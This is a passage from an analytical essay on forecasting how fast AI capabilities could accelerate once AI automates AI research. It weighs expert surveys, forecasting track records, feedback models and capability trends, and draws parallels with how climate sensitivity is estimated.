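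AI Impacts asked two other questions about speed, each to a separate group. Both assumed that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years, and an 80% chance within thirty. The median chance that machines would become vastly better than people at all professions was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

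Those last figures come closest to a forecast of the time between two capability levels. Taken at face value, they imply that a takeoff of under two years is unlikely and that there is a 40% chance it takes more than thirty years or never happens. But the forecast period begins only when AI can do "every task", which includes physical work. AI might have automated AI research years earlier, so much of the acceleration could already be over by then.

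Two of the three medians were the same in 2023 as in 2016, and the third rose from 50% to 60%. Between 2022 and 2023, however, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier. Researchers may have had a settled view of takeoff speed that the progress of those years gave them no reason to change, or few of them may have had a detailed view to revise.

The wording of the questions strongly affected the forecast dates. When AI Impacts asked for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, the forecast was 17 years away. When it instead named future years and asked for the probability by each, the forecasts reached 50% at 34 years. Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks moved the combined forecast from 2047 to 2116, although the two descriptions are nearly equivalent. Grace and colleagues count such effects as evidence against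 the accuracy of the forecasts. They did not test the speed questions this way, so the effect of wording on those answers is unknown.

### Specialists and superforecasters

A pilot survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute defined acceleration more precisely, as effective compute growing by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. METR (2025) reports that eight specialists in forecasting AI gave this threefold acceleration a median probability of 20%. Ten *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in general forecasting, gave it 8%.

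The two-year period would have to begin by the end of 2026. METR later found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, which is short of a factor of three. But METR used a different measure and compared the pace with 2024 and 2025, when progress was already faster than in most of the earlier period.

Participants in the pilot also said how their forecasts would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The specialists' median barely moved, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how informative each group considered that result. The superforecasters' medians implied that it was about 2.5 times as probable if a threefold acceleration were coming as if it were not. For specialists the ratio is 1.03, perhaps because they already expected AI to succeed at such projects. These ratios are very rough because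 they come from the medians of so few people, but conditional forecasts, unlike a single probability, show which evidence would change a forecaster's mind.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger panel, also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters. The report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI in 2030 would best match a "rapid" progress scenario. But the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal explains why the difference matters.

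To adapt titotal's example, suppose an expert believes that 90% of panellists would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and 20% would choose it even if progress were not. An expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should then answer 36%, while one who answers 23% gives it only a 4% chance. The institute corrected its wording, but at least one panellist admitted to misreading the question, so the published 23% probably mixes answers to different questions. Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the error, also objected that even the "slow" scenario included household robots able to load a dishwasher by 2030. This high baseline may have raised the answers.

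The panel's forecasts of time horizons are easier to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026, when the longest task that AI could complete with 80% reliability took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and 8 hours by 2030. The first forecast implies a doubling about every seven months. After that, the horizon would double only 1.2 times in three to four years, or once every 29 to 39 months. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2028, which implies a doubling every 10 to 20 months after 2026.

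Each group's medians thus imply a slowdown. The medians come from separate questions, and a panellist could give both answers and still think a sharp acceleration is possible. But they give little sign that panellists typically expect a fast takeoff.

### Track record

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters forecast global risks. Four of the questions that have since been resolved were about AI. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

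| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Rapid improvement in language models drove all four results, so they are closer to one test of the forecasters than to four. Across all 38 questions with known answers, including some on weapons and green technology, the groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. The median forecasts were much more accurate than individual ones, but they did not show an advantage over extrapolation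 either.

Later forecasts have also been too low. In late 2025 the median panel expert expected the best model to solve 33% of the hard problems in a programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that level soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that this meant solving 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved 3 between them, so the jump was smaller than it looks. The time-horizon forecast for the end of 2026 was little more accurate. On 8 May, before the survey for that forecast closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos.

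Researchers' forecasts have sometimes moved later over time. In the 2025 journal version of the AI Impacts paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare forecasts for 18 tasks that also appeared in the 2016 survey. Researchers in the newer surveys gave later dates for 15 of them.

These results all test forecasts of when AI would reach a given level, whereas takeoff speed depends on the time between two levels. If experts place both levels five years too late, their estimate of the time between them is still correct. But if they are late because they expect steady progress while the real pace is rising, they will also overestimate that time. The time-horizon forecasts fit this second explanation, but one large model can beat a forecast without a lasting change in pace.

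### What experts know and what they repeat

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Sixteen doubted explosive growth because of technical constraints, though only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. The interviewers found many participants through recommendations or by searching for papers on self-improvement, so these counts do not represent the field, and the reasons the researchers gave are more useful.

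Fifteen of them distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad. People who have spent years choosing experiments have practical knowledge of this that no benchmark fully captures. That knowledge helps in judging how far to trust a model such as Jones's law, whose simplest version treats all research effort as one quantity.

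Researchers at AI companies also see results before publication, including some that will never be published. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to reserve models capable of AI research for internal use. Outsiders would then depend more on what insiders say and have less chance to check it.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One former company researcher attributed the difference to having watched earlier objections prove false. But interviewees also mentioned that believers tend to join the companies, that companies have investors to impress, and that academics who discuss an intelligence explosion risk looking like cranks. We therefore can't treat the gap between the groups as a measure of what insiders know. People also interpret public facts differently. *When AI Builds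 AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes some observers who see current AI-assisted research as the start of Good's feedback loop and others who see fairly ordinary tools.

Much of what experts say comes from public sources. Four interviewees mentioned the growing length of tasks that AI can do, and one suggested using METR's trend to put a 40-hour horizon "on a calendar". The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected 92 gigawatts of large data centres by 2030, well inside the International Energy Agency's published range of 62 to 108. Experts and modellers are sometimes the same people. OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki, the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the takeoff modellers Davidson and Eth all co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues.

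Experts who draw on the same sources can still disagree, however. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Their individual judgment must therefore affect their conclusions, but it could be adding noise as easily as insight.

### Expert opinion as a stream or as a source of priors

An analyst could treat expert opinion about takeoff speed as a line of evidence with its own likelihood, or ask experts about a model's parameters and use their answers as priors. The second approach resembles that of Sherwood and colleagues, who relied on judgment for individual inputs but not for climate sensitivity itself.

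To treat expert forecasts as a separate stream of evidence, an analyst must estimate how probable the experts' answers would be at each possible takeoff speed, given the evidence already in the calculation. Suppose fast and slow takeoff start out equally probable, and a published model favours fast by 3 to 1. An expert reads it, adds unpublished results that favour fast by 2 to 1, and reports odds of 6 to 1, or 86%. An analyst who multiplies the model's 3 by the expert's 6 gets 18 to 1, or 95%. The correct answer is 86%, because only the unpublished results are new. If the expert had known nothing beyond the model, the forecast should not have changed the odds.

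To avoid this mistake, the analyst could ask experts how strong their unpublished evidence is on its own. The analyst could also map what each forecast depends on. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters about AI risk and built simplified networks of questions whose answers would change a later forecast. A similar network for takeoff speed would show which opinions depend on METR's trend.

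The analyst also needs to know how accurate experts are and how correlated their errors are. No AI takeoff has occurred, so forecasts of its speed can't yet be checked, and accuracy in forecasting benchmarks is a distant substitute. Correlation matters even more in a large survey. If the errors of the 299 AI Impacts respondents had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average would be about as informative as two independent opinions.

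Using expert forecasts as priors on a model's inputs avoids the need for a likelihood of the experts' overall opinion. Two posts have compared forecasts from the 2022 tournament with the inputs of models that predict when transformative AI will arrive. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* covers Ajeya Cotra's model, which depends on hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency, and *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* covers a model by Epoch AI. For takeoff speed, the equivalent inputs would include the duplication exponent θ, the difficulty exponent β, and the shortest possible training cycle.

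Experts don't think in exponents, so surveys have to ask about things they can observe. AI Impacts came close when it asked how much slower progress would have been over the past decade with half the research effort. Under Jones's law, halving effort immediately cuts the pace by 1 − 2^(−θ), so an answer of 30% would imply a θ of about 0.5. Over a decade, the answer also depends on β, because slower progress would have left more easy ideas unused. More respondents than expected answered 0% or 100%, so Grace and colleagues suspected that people had misunderstood the question.

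Experts would also have to consider θ and β together. Someone who believes θ is high may have reasons to think β is high too, and sampling the two independently would then overstate that person's uncertainty about r. Priors should also exclude data that the calculation will use later, such as Epoch AI's estimate of r for image recognition.

Careful priors can't make up for a wrong equation, so experts would need to say how much they trust each model as well as what values they would put into it. Priors are still the more practical use of expert opinion for now, because an AI company's staff have no experience of takeoff but do know how long training runs last and how often results from small experiments hold up in large models.

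## Whether the streams can be tied to one quantity

The five streams of evidence about AI come in different units. Feedback models give a value of r, capability trends a doubling time, company measurements a speed-up factor, economic history a record of past accelerations, and expert surveys the probability of a given change within a given number of years. Bayes' rule can combine them only if an analyst can predict what each stream should look like at any proposed takeoff speed. Sherwood and colleagues could do this for the climate because one equation containing λ applied to satellite data, the industrial era and the ice age.

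### What could replace conservation of energy

Part of that equation is a law of nature, because energy that enters a planet and does not leave must always heat something. The rest is an approximation that treats the extra energy lost to space as proportional to the warming. Scientists can use the law to check their measurements, since the heat that satellites detect entering the planet should appear in the ocean. Marvel and Webb note that researchers estimate today's imbalance from satellite data, ocean data or both.

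The closest equivalent in AI is the rule that effective compute equals physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. This is true by definition, so no measurement could contradict it, and it sets no limit on how fast efficiency can grow. It also doesn't help settle disputes. Three ways of measuring efficiency growth give results that differ by about a factor of ten, and unlike with missing heat, researchers have no second place to look for the missing efficiency.

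That leaves Jones's law, which is comparable to the approximate part of the climate equation, without a conservation law underneath it.

### r or years

If the stock of chips is fixed and AI does all the research, Jones's law gives the time T that software takes to become G times as efficient:

T = (1 − G^(−β(r−1))) / (g₀β(r−1))

Here g₀ is the growth rate of efficiency when full automation begins, and β is the difficulty exponent. (If r is exactly 1, T is ln G / g₀.)

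All three lines of climate evidence bore on λ, so each could correct the others. The AI streams mostly bear on different parts of the formula, so they are less able to correct each other. Feedback models and past trends provide estimates of r and β, company measurements help with g₀, and expert forecasts come closest to estimating T itself. A better measurement of today's speed-up, for example, reduces the uncertainty in T but not in r.

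One could avoid some of this by making r the target. Tadepalli points out that the level of AI technology has no natural units, so data on growth rates cannot determine θ and β separately, but can determine the ratio r if one measures efficiency by how much research labour the chips supply.

But r alone doesn't determine how long takeoff lasts, because the starting pace matters just as much. With r at 0.8, changing the starting pace from yearly tripling to monthly doubling shortens the time to a thousandfold gain about as much as raising r to 1.5 does.

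Climate scientists risked less by choosing one measure. Sherwood and colleagues found that, across a set of climate models, S had a correlation of 0.94 with the full long-term warming and 0.81 with the warming reached by the time gradually rising carbon dioxide has doubled. They concluded that their findings would still hold with a different measure. Nobody has a set of realistic simulations of AI takeoff to test whether r tracks the number of years.

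The number of years between two capability levels also avoids a problem of scale. Ord gives the example of chess Elo ratings. A program's rating is the logarithm of its strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in rating, and therefore exponentially in strength. Analysts using different scales would disagree about whether progress was accelerating, but they would agree on the date when a program first beat the world champion. Measuring the years between levels only requires ranking systems by capability.

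The levels still need careful definition. An infinite METR time horizon, for example, would be a bad definition of superintelligence. Ord compares the time horizon to the average time between a machine's failures. The horizon could become infinite just because AI had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer tasks METR tests, even if its other abilities still lagged behind people's.

Using years also makes the result depend on G, the distance between the levels, which nobody knows. G matters most at the slow end of the range. If efficiency starts out tripling every year, changing G from a thousand to a million adds about three weeks to T when r is 1.5, but 54 years when r is 0.8.

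A target of this kind may seem artificial, but so was S, which describes an experiment that scientists can run only in climate models. An AI assessment could similarly specify two capability levels, how fast the stock of chips grows, and whether any rules delay progress. The number of years between the two levels is a better target than r, which can be one of the inputs.

### A correction for each stream

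Once the target quantity is defined, each stream of evidence needs a correction for how its conditions differed from the target's. Climate researchers make similar corrections for the uneven pattern of recent warming and the colder state of the ice age.

Most estimates of r come from periods when companies were adding chips as well as researchers. A study of algorithmic progress described earlier accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli calculates that a factor of 2,700 came from innovations that help more as training runs grow, leaving only a factor of 2.6 that is independent of scale. Dividing by the growth rate of research staff since 2022 gives an r of 0.93 for the whole gain and 0.10 for the part that is independent of scale. The periods don't match, so these figures are only illustrative. The right correction lies between them, because a company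 with a large fixed stock of chips could still benefit from a new method that works best at large scale, though it wouldn't get the further gains that come from growing.

Capability trends need a similar correction. Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the recent growth in METR's time horizon to software, so without growth in training compute the doubling time would be about 285 days instead of 131. Two other ways of dividing the growth put software's share at 40% and 52%, so this correction is better supported than most. But the 285-day figure still depends on research staff growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. An analyst still has to replace those people with automated researchers, which again requires estimating how much research AI can do.

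Measured speed-ups inside companies come from partial automation. In Tadepalli's model, there is a ceiling on how much research people and AI can do together while some tasks still need people, even if AI labour is unlimited:

ceiling = human research staff / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ describes how easily one task can replace another. With σ at 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 times what the staff could do alone when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90%. If tasks cannot replace each other at all (σ = 0), the ceilings are only 2 and 10. A speed-up of 1.7 today is compatible with all four figures. The correction from partial to full automation could therefore be much larger than the quantity that METR measured.

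Economic history gives evidence about a feedback loop in which better technology supported more people, who then improved technology further. In Kremer's models, better technology raised the population 3 to 10 times as strongly as better software raises the number of automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips. Past growth rates therefore need a large reduction before they apply to software, and the evidence is better suited to a broad prior than to a likelihood.

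Expert forecasts are already in years, but they often cover a different period. In the AI Impacts surveys, for example, the period begins only once machines can do physical work too, so the forecasts may leave out the fastest part of takeoff.

| Evidence | What was different | Correction | What its size is based on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate: warming since 1850 | The ocean warmed in an unusual pattern | Make λ less negative by 0.5 (90% range 0 to 1) | Climate models and ocean temperature data |
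| Climate: ice age | Feedbacks may be different in a cold world | Make λ less negative by 0.5 at 5 K of cooling (likely range 0 to 1) | Climate models and published studies |
| AI: estimates of r | The stock of chips was growing | Multiply r by between about 0.1 and 1 | Retraining older designs at several sizes |
| AI: time-horizon trend | Chips and staff were both growing | Keep about 46% of the growth (range 31% to 71%), then replace staff growth with AI labour | Past growth in compute and efficiency for the first step, models of automation for the second |
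| AI: speed-ups in companies | People still did much of the work | Raise the factor of 1.2 to 2.1 by an unknown amount | Models of automation with no data from late stages |
| AI: economic history | Technology supported more people, not more software | Reduce the response of research labour to technology by a factor of 3 to 10 | The share of output that went to land |
| AI: expert surveys | The clock started at a different level | Start earlier, by an unknown number of years | Judgment |

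The climate corrections are large. According to Marvel and Webb, allowing for the warming pattern moves the value of λ that best fits the historical record from −1.53 to −1.0, a change of about a third. So the need for large corrections does not by itself rule out combining the AI streams. The harder problem is that no one can use data to justify an upper limit on several of the AI corrections.

### When the returns change

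The formula for T assumes that r stays constant throughout takeoff, but r can change even in a model whose exponents are fixed. Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks and supplies 100 times as much labour as people do. The tasks left to people are then the main constraint, so progress depends mostly on the capability return of 3.45, and Tadepalli's formulas and central estimates give an overall r of about 3.2. When AI can do 95% of tasks, the overall r is 1.7, and at 99.5% it is 1.1, close to the efficiency return of 1.07.

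An analyst who estimated r early in takeoff and applied it throughout would therefore expect far too much acceleration. Using separate numbers for efficiency and capability avoids that mistake but adds another uncertain input. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, so a single number may be adequate late in takeoff, when the lower return dominates.

r can also fall because software is approaching the best that the chips allow. Suppose it starts at 1.5 and falls to 0.5 over a thousandfold gain in efficiency, dropping by the same amount with each doubling. If β is 1 and efficiency is tripling every year at the start, the gain takes 3.7 years instead of the 1.8 years it would take with r fixed at 1.5. Measurements at the start would be identical in the two cases.

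Climate feedbacks change too. Melting ice uncovers darker ground, for example, but only while there is ice left to melt. Climate scientists accounted for this by adding a term, α (unrelated to Tadepalli's α), for how much λ changes with each degree of warming. Sherwood and colleagues gave it a central value of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

That prior was essential. When Marvel and Webb instead treated all values of α and λ as equally probable, the ice-age data barely constrained λ. The calculation gave considerable weight to combinations of a positive λ, which would mean an unstable climate, and very large changes in feedback between cold and warm worlds. To learn about the future from the past, they write, "we must have some information about how they relate".

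Climate scientists have that information because they can simulate both an ice age and a world with more carbon dioxide, using physics that applies to both. There is no comparable way to simulate research by AI systems more capable than any that exist. Companies could re-estimate r every few months as automation proceeds, but this would reveal changes only as they happened. An assessment would therefore have to use a wide prior for the change in r, which would have the same effect as it did for the ice age.

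The equation itself is also disputed. Ord shows that growth can outpace any exponential without approaching an asymptote, and expects acceleration to end when research cycles can't get any shorter. If that's right, the same AI programme would appear to have r above 1, then equal to 1, then below 1.

An assessment could include several such equations and average their results, as Marvel and Webb recommend for climate. But the evidence may hardly change the weight each equation gets. In their ice-age example, odds of 1.33 to 1 would shift two equally weighted models to 57% and 43%.

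The data on AI would probably do even less to distinguish the models. The rival equations make similar predictions for a period when people do most of the research, and Epoch AI found that several differently shaped curves predicted recent progress almost equally well. The weights would therefore stay close to the ones the organisers chose at the start. Averaging would still prevent an assessment from reporting a narrow range that depends on one equation, though it wouldn't show which equation is right.

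### Pace as a choice

How long takeoff lasts also depends on what people allow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers and governments can change the risk (Amodei, 2026). They can also change the speed. Amodei wants the law to require a wait before a much stronger model can help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the proposed wait is 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own and is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

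The length of takeoff could vary even if r stayed the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence takes five successive models and each takes a month to build, so takeoff lasts five months. A wait of 60 to 90 days for each model would extend it to between 15 and 20 months, while a 14-day wait would extend it to a little over seven. The extension would be smaller if companies made progress with their older models during the wait, or advanced in steps too small to trigger the rule.

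S doesn't depend on how much coal people burn, so climate scientists can estimate it first and then calculate the warming under several emissions paths. An AI assessment could likewise estimate T without compulsory delays and then add the effect of each proposed rule.

The separation is less clean for AI, because AI policy could change r, whereas emissions policy can't change the physics behind λ. Tadepalli suggests that a regulator could prevent a software intelligence explosion by limiting progress in efficiency, and calculates that, at the central estimate, lowering the efficiency return by about 6% would be enough. Ord mentions another option, a limit on how much capabilities may increase each month. A binding limit of this kind would almost entirely determine the length of takeoff, and estimates of r would show only how much faster AI could have progressed without it.

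Companies' choices also affect the evidence. If Anthropic's delay flattens its capability trend in early 2027, an analyst who doesn't know about the delay could mistake the flattening for falling returns to research. Analysts would need companies to publish when they paused and for how long, just as climate scientists need a record of volcanic eruptions to interpret a cool year.

### Which parts of the method carry over

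AI researchers can adopt the most useful parts of the climate assessment in full, because those parts don't depend on physics. They can agree on one quantity before collecting estimates of it, state a correction and its range for every stream of evidence, and write storylines that list what would have to be true for takeoff to last three months or thirty years. No published work on takeoff has yet done all three.

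A shared equation can only partly tie the streams together. Jones's law can connect estimates of r with a starting pace and a number of years, and it is most reliable over modest gains in efficiency, where r has had little time to change. Over a thousandfold gain, it is only one of several possible models. Multiplying likelihoods is still valid if the calculation includes all the uncertain inputs, not just r, but it will narrow the answer less than it did for climate sensitivity because few of the streams inform the same input. Model averaging can represent disagreement about the equation but does little to reduce it. Separating technology from policy works only for rules that don't affect r.

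AI has no counterpart to conservation of energy, or to simulations that can estimate a correction for conditions nobody has observed. More data from before full automation won't make up for the lack of either. An assessment should therefore publish the value of T under each main assumption about how r changes, alongside any average. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a narrow range came from the evidence or from the choice of equation.

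## Which streams are independent enough to combine

Even with an agreed target and equation, an analyst has to check the streams for shared errors before multiplying their likelihoods. Sherwood and colleagues accepted that some overlap between the lines of climate evidence was inevitable, since scientists talk to each other and share views, and looked for overlaps large enough to change the answer. Such overlaps are a bigger problem for the AI streams, because a few organisations supply most of the recent data and many of the same people interpret it.

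### A test for dependence

Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, express conditional independence in terms of prediction. For an analyst who already knows the true climate sensitivity, S, learning one observation, B, should not improve the prediction of another, A:

p(A | B, S) = p(A | S)

They tried this on a very simple climate model. With S fixed at 3.5°C, they simulated the twentieth century and the last ice age many times, drawing the other uncertain inputs at random. From S alone, they would predict twentieth-century warming of 0.85°C, give or take 0.4°C. As long as modern aerosols and ice-age dust varied independently, the ice-age result did not help predict how far each simulation's twentieth-century warming would be from 0.85°C.

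Annan and Hargreaves then made one change. They assumed that the dust and the aerosols had equally strong effects, which is plausible because both alter clouds. Now a simulation with a mild ice age usually had more twentieth-century warming than predicted, because weak dust cooling implied weak aerosol cooling. Yet each stream's own relationship to S was exactly the same as before, so studying the streams one at a time can't reveal that they are dependent.

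Checking whether streams of evidence agree cannot show whether they are independent. Annan and Hargreaves mention two climate models, one French and one American, that produce unusually similar temperature maps without any obvious common ancestry. Such models may be similar because both are right. Judging dependence requires looking at how researchers produced the results.

Under this definition, two observations are independent for an analyst who doesn't know about a link between them, because that analyst can't use one to predict the other. Annan and Hargreaves accept this awkward consequence. It makes sense as a statement about beliefs, but it means an analyst who knows less can get a narrower range than one who knows more. For example, outsiders can't tell how much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment overlaps with public data, so by the strict definition they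 could treat it as independent. It is safer to assume an overlap wherever a company hides the origin of its data.

Philosophers of science have long argued that varied evidence supports a conclusion better than more evidence of the same kind, because a single mistake is less likely to explain all of it. The number of results matters much less. Climate models, for example, share biases that averaging doesn't remove. Annan and Hargreaves calculate that if the errors of 19 models had been independent, the models would have fixed climate sensitivity at 3.2°C, plus or minus 0.3°C, with 95% confidence. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the limit on their combined precision is often remarkably low. The published values of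 r are also dependent, since several of them come from the history of image recognition.

Repetition does help when nobody knows whether an instrument works at all, because a series of orderly readings is some evidence that it isn't producing noise. METR's time horizon deserves some trust for this reason, since it has risen fairly smoothly through many generations of models. But a smooth trend doesn't show that the time horizon measures the ability to do AI research.

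### The streams in pairs

The table shows the result of the test for each pair of AI streams. "Weak" means that finding a serious mistake in one stream would hardly change how an analyst reads the other, and "strong" means it would change that reading a lot. The ratings are judgments based on how researchers produced each stream, since nobody has measured the correlations.

| Pair | Shared data | Shared models | Shared sources | Shared people | Dependence |
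|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback models, AI trends | Time horizons, efficiency estimates | Effective compute as chips times efficiency | METR, Epoch AI | Anson Ho, Parker Whitfill | Strong |
| Feedback models, company measurements | Staff numbers | Rules for trading labour against compute | OpenAI, Anthropic | Few | Moderate |
| Feedback models, economic history | Research productivity in other fields | Jones's law | Epoch AI | Davidson, Erdil, Ho | Moderate |
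| Feedback models, expert forecasts | Published values of r | Jones's law, for some experts | Forethought, Epoch AI | Davidson, Eth | Strong |
| AI trends, company measurements | Benchmark scores | Capability indices | METR, AI companies | METR staff | Strong for indices, weak for timed work |
| AI trends, economic history | None | Accelerating curves | None | Few | Weak |
| AI trends, expert forecasts | Time horizons, benchmark scores | Extrapolation | METR, Epoch AI | Forecasters who also study trends | Strong |
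| Company measurements, economic history | None | Jones's law, in extrapolations | None | Few | Weak |
| Company measurements, expert forecasts | Internal results | None | AI companies | Company staff | Strong |
| Economic history, expert forecasts | Past growth rates | The feedback argument | None | Davidson | Moderate |

Shared people are probably the least serious of the four kinds of overlap, and shared data and shared models can do more damage. Tadepalli thanks Davidson, Chan, Wu and Cunningham for comments, and all four have written other papers on the same feedback loop. A community this small may settle too early on one way of framing a problem, but that doesn't make its measurements wrong.

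### Time horizons in two streams

The best-known capability trend comes from METR's tasks, and so do two inputs to Tadepalli's capability return: the growth of the time horizon and the spread of task lengths.

METR's tasks have clearer goals than most research, so AI may be improving faster on them than on research. If this makes the measured growth in time horizon 30% too high, the capability trend is too steep, and the capability return should be about 2.65 instead of 3.45. This dependence is reinforcing, because the same error would make both streams overstate the speed of takeoff.

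A different mistake in the same data would partly cancel out in the capability return. If METR overestimates how long people need for the longest tasks, the horizon seems to grow faster than it does. But long tasks also seem to make up more of the work than they do, so each doubling seems to automate too little of it. The capability trend on its own includes only the first error, so nothing offsets it.

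Tadepalli's simulations draw all six inputs independently, on the grounds that they come from unrelated sources. The horizon and the task lengths are a partial exception, because Tadepalli deliberately took both from the same set of tasks so that they would match. The simulations do allow for one overlap. The growth of research staff is the denominator of both the capability return and the efficiency return, so an error in it moves both the same way. With the published input ranges, this produces a correlation of only about 0.1 between the two returns, because the other inputs are far less certain.

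Sherwood and colleagues used climate models to help estimate both the cloud feedbacks and the correction for uneven ocean warming. They defended this partly by pointing out that the feedbacks depend on how clouds respond to the global average temperature, while the correction depends on regional differences, and that the two appear uncorrelated across climate models. AI researchers can't run an equivalent check because they have no collection of simulated AI industries in which to test whether errors in horizon growth and task length are correlated.

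### The 2024 acceleration

Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in METR's time horizon and in an index of mathematics benchmarks all sped up around 2024. These measures confirm each other less strongly than they appear to, because researchers built them in similar ways. All three fit S-shaped curves that relate a model's chance of success to the gap between its ability and the difficulty of the test. All three also join easier tests suited to early models with harder tests suited to later ones. Many of the harder tests appeared at about the same time as reasoning models and emphasise mathematics, programming and problems with many steps, which makes it harder to separate a change in the models from a change in the tests.

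Steady progress in reliability can look like an acceleration when the tests move from short tasks to long ones. Suppose a model's chance of getting any one step right rises from 90% to 95%. Its score on one-step tasks rises by 5 points, but its score on tasks that require 14 correct steps in a row rises by 26 points, from 23% to 49%.

The statistical fits correct for some of this, but imperfectly. METR uses a single slope for each model across short and long tasks, and Epoch AI assumes all benchmark curves have the same basic shape. In the data behind the ECI, benchmarks released since 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do.

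WeirdML uses one set of tasks throughout and showed no acceleration, as one would expect if changing tests had caused the bend. But its unusual conditions could also explain why it showed no bend, so this result doesn't establish that changing tests was the cause.

The timing of the acceleration at individual companies is evidence that at least some of it was real. The scores of OpenAI's models began rising faster in 2024 and those of Anthropic's only in late 2025, although the ECI uses the same scale for both. If the scale were distorted at a particular score, both companies' trends should have steepened as their models passed that score. But the newer benchmarks might instead favour reasoning models, which OpenAI released first, and the trends would then steepen at different times.

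Epoch AI adds that several changes came within a few months of each other, including more computing power for answering questions, more reinforcement learning and written reasoning. These changes are good reasons to expect a real acceleration. But if Epoch AI found that the newer benchmarks exaggerated progress, the bend in METR's trend would also look less convincing, so the three measures should count as little more than one piece of evidence for an acceleration.

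### Compute, efficiency and capability as one record

Scaling laws, growth in training compute, algorithmic efficiency and capability indices are closely connected, although researchers often present them as separate findings. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, fits one statistical model to many benchmark scores. It uses the resulting scale both to chart capability over time and to estimate how fast algorithms have improved. The result for algorithms is consistent with earlier work, but any distortion in the capability scale would also distort the estimate.

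Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on scaling laws. Analysts use a scaling law to estimate the gain in capability expected from more computing power, subtract it from the total gain, and attribute the rest to better algorithms.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an index rises 15 points a year and that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points. Effective compute must then be growing tenfold a year. If training compute grows fourfold, efficiency must be growing 2.5-fold. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by 0.86, Tadepalli's figure for research staff, gives an r of 1.07. The table shows how r would change if one of the measurements were wrong.

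| What is true | Growth in effective compute | Growth in training compute | Growth in efficiency | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the measurements are right | 10 times | 4 times | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Training compute grew only threefold | 10 times | 3 times | 3.3 times | 1.40 |
| Capability rose by only 12 points | 6.3 times | 4 times | 1.6 times | 0.53 |

An error in training compute does not affect a forecast of total progress if chips keep growing at the same rate, because overstating the contribution of chips understates that of algorithms by the same factor. In a software intelligence explosion, however, only efficiency matters, so the error does not cancel, and r is 1.40 instead of 1.07. The effect of the dependence therefore varies with the quantity the assessment is estimating.

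An error in the index that makes the capability trend too steep also makes r too high, and the subtraction magnifies the error in r. In the example, overstating the index by a quarter doubles r.

Scaling laws, compute trends, capability indices and most efficiency estimates belong in a single likelihood because they draw on many of the same training runs. Multiplying separate likelihoods would count those runs several times. An analyst would instead fit them together, so that the parts have to add up to the observed total.

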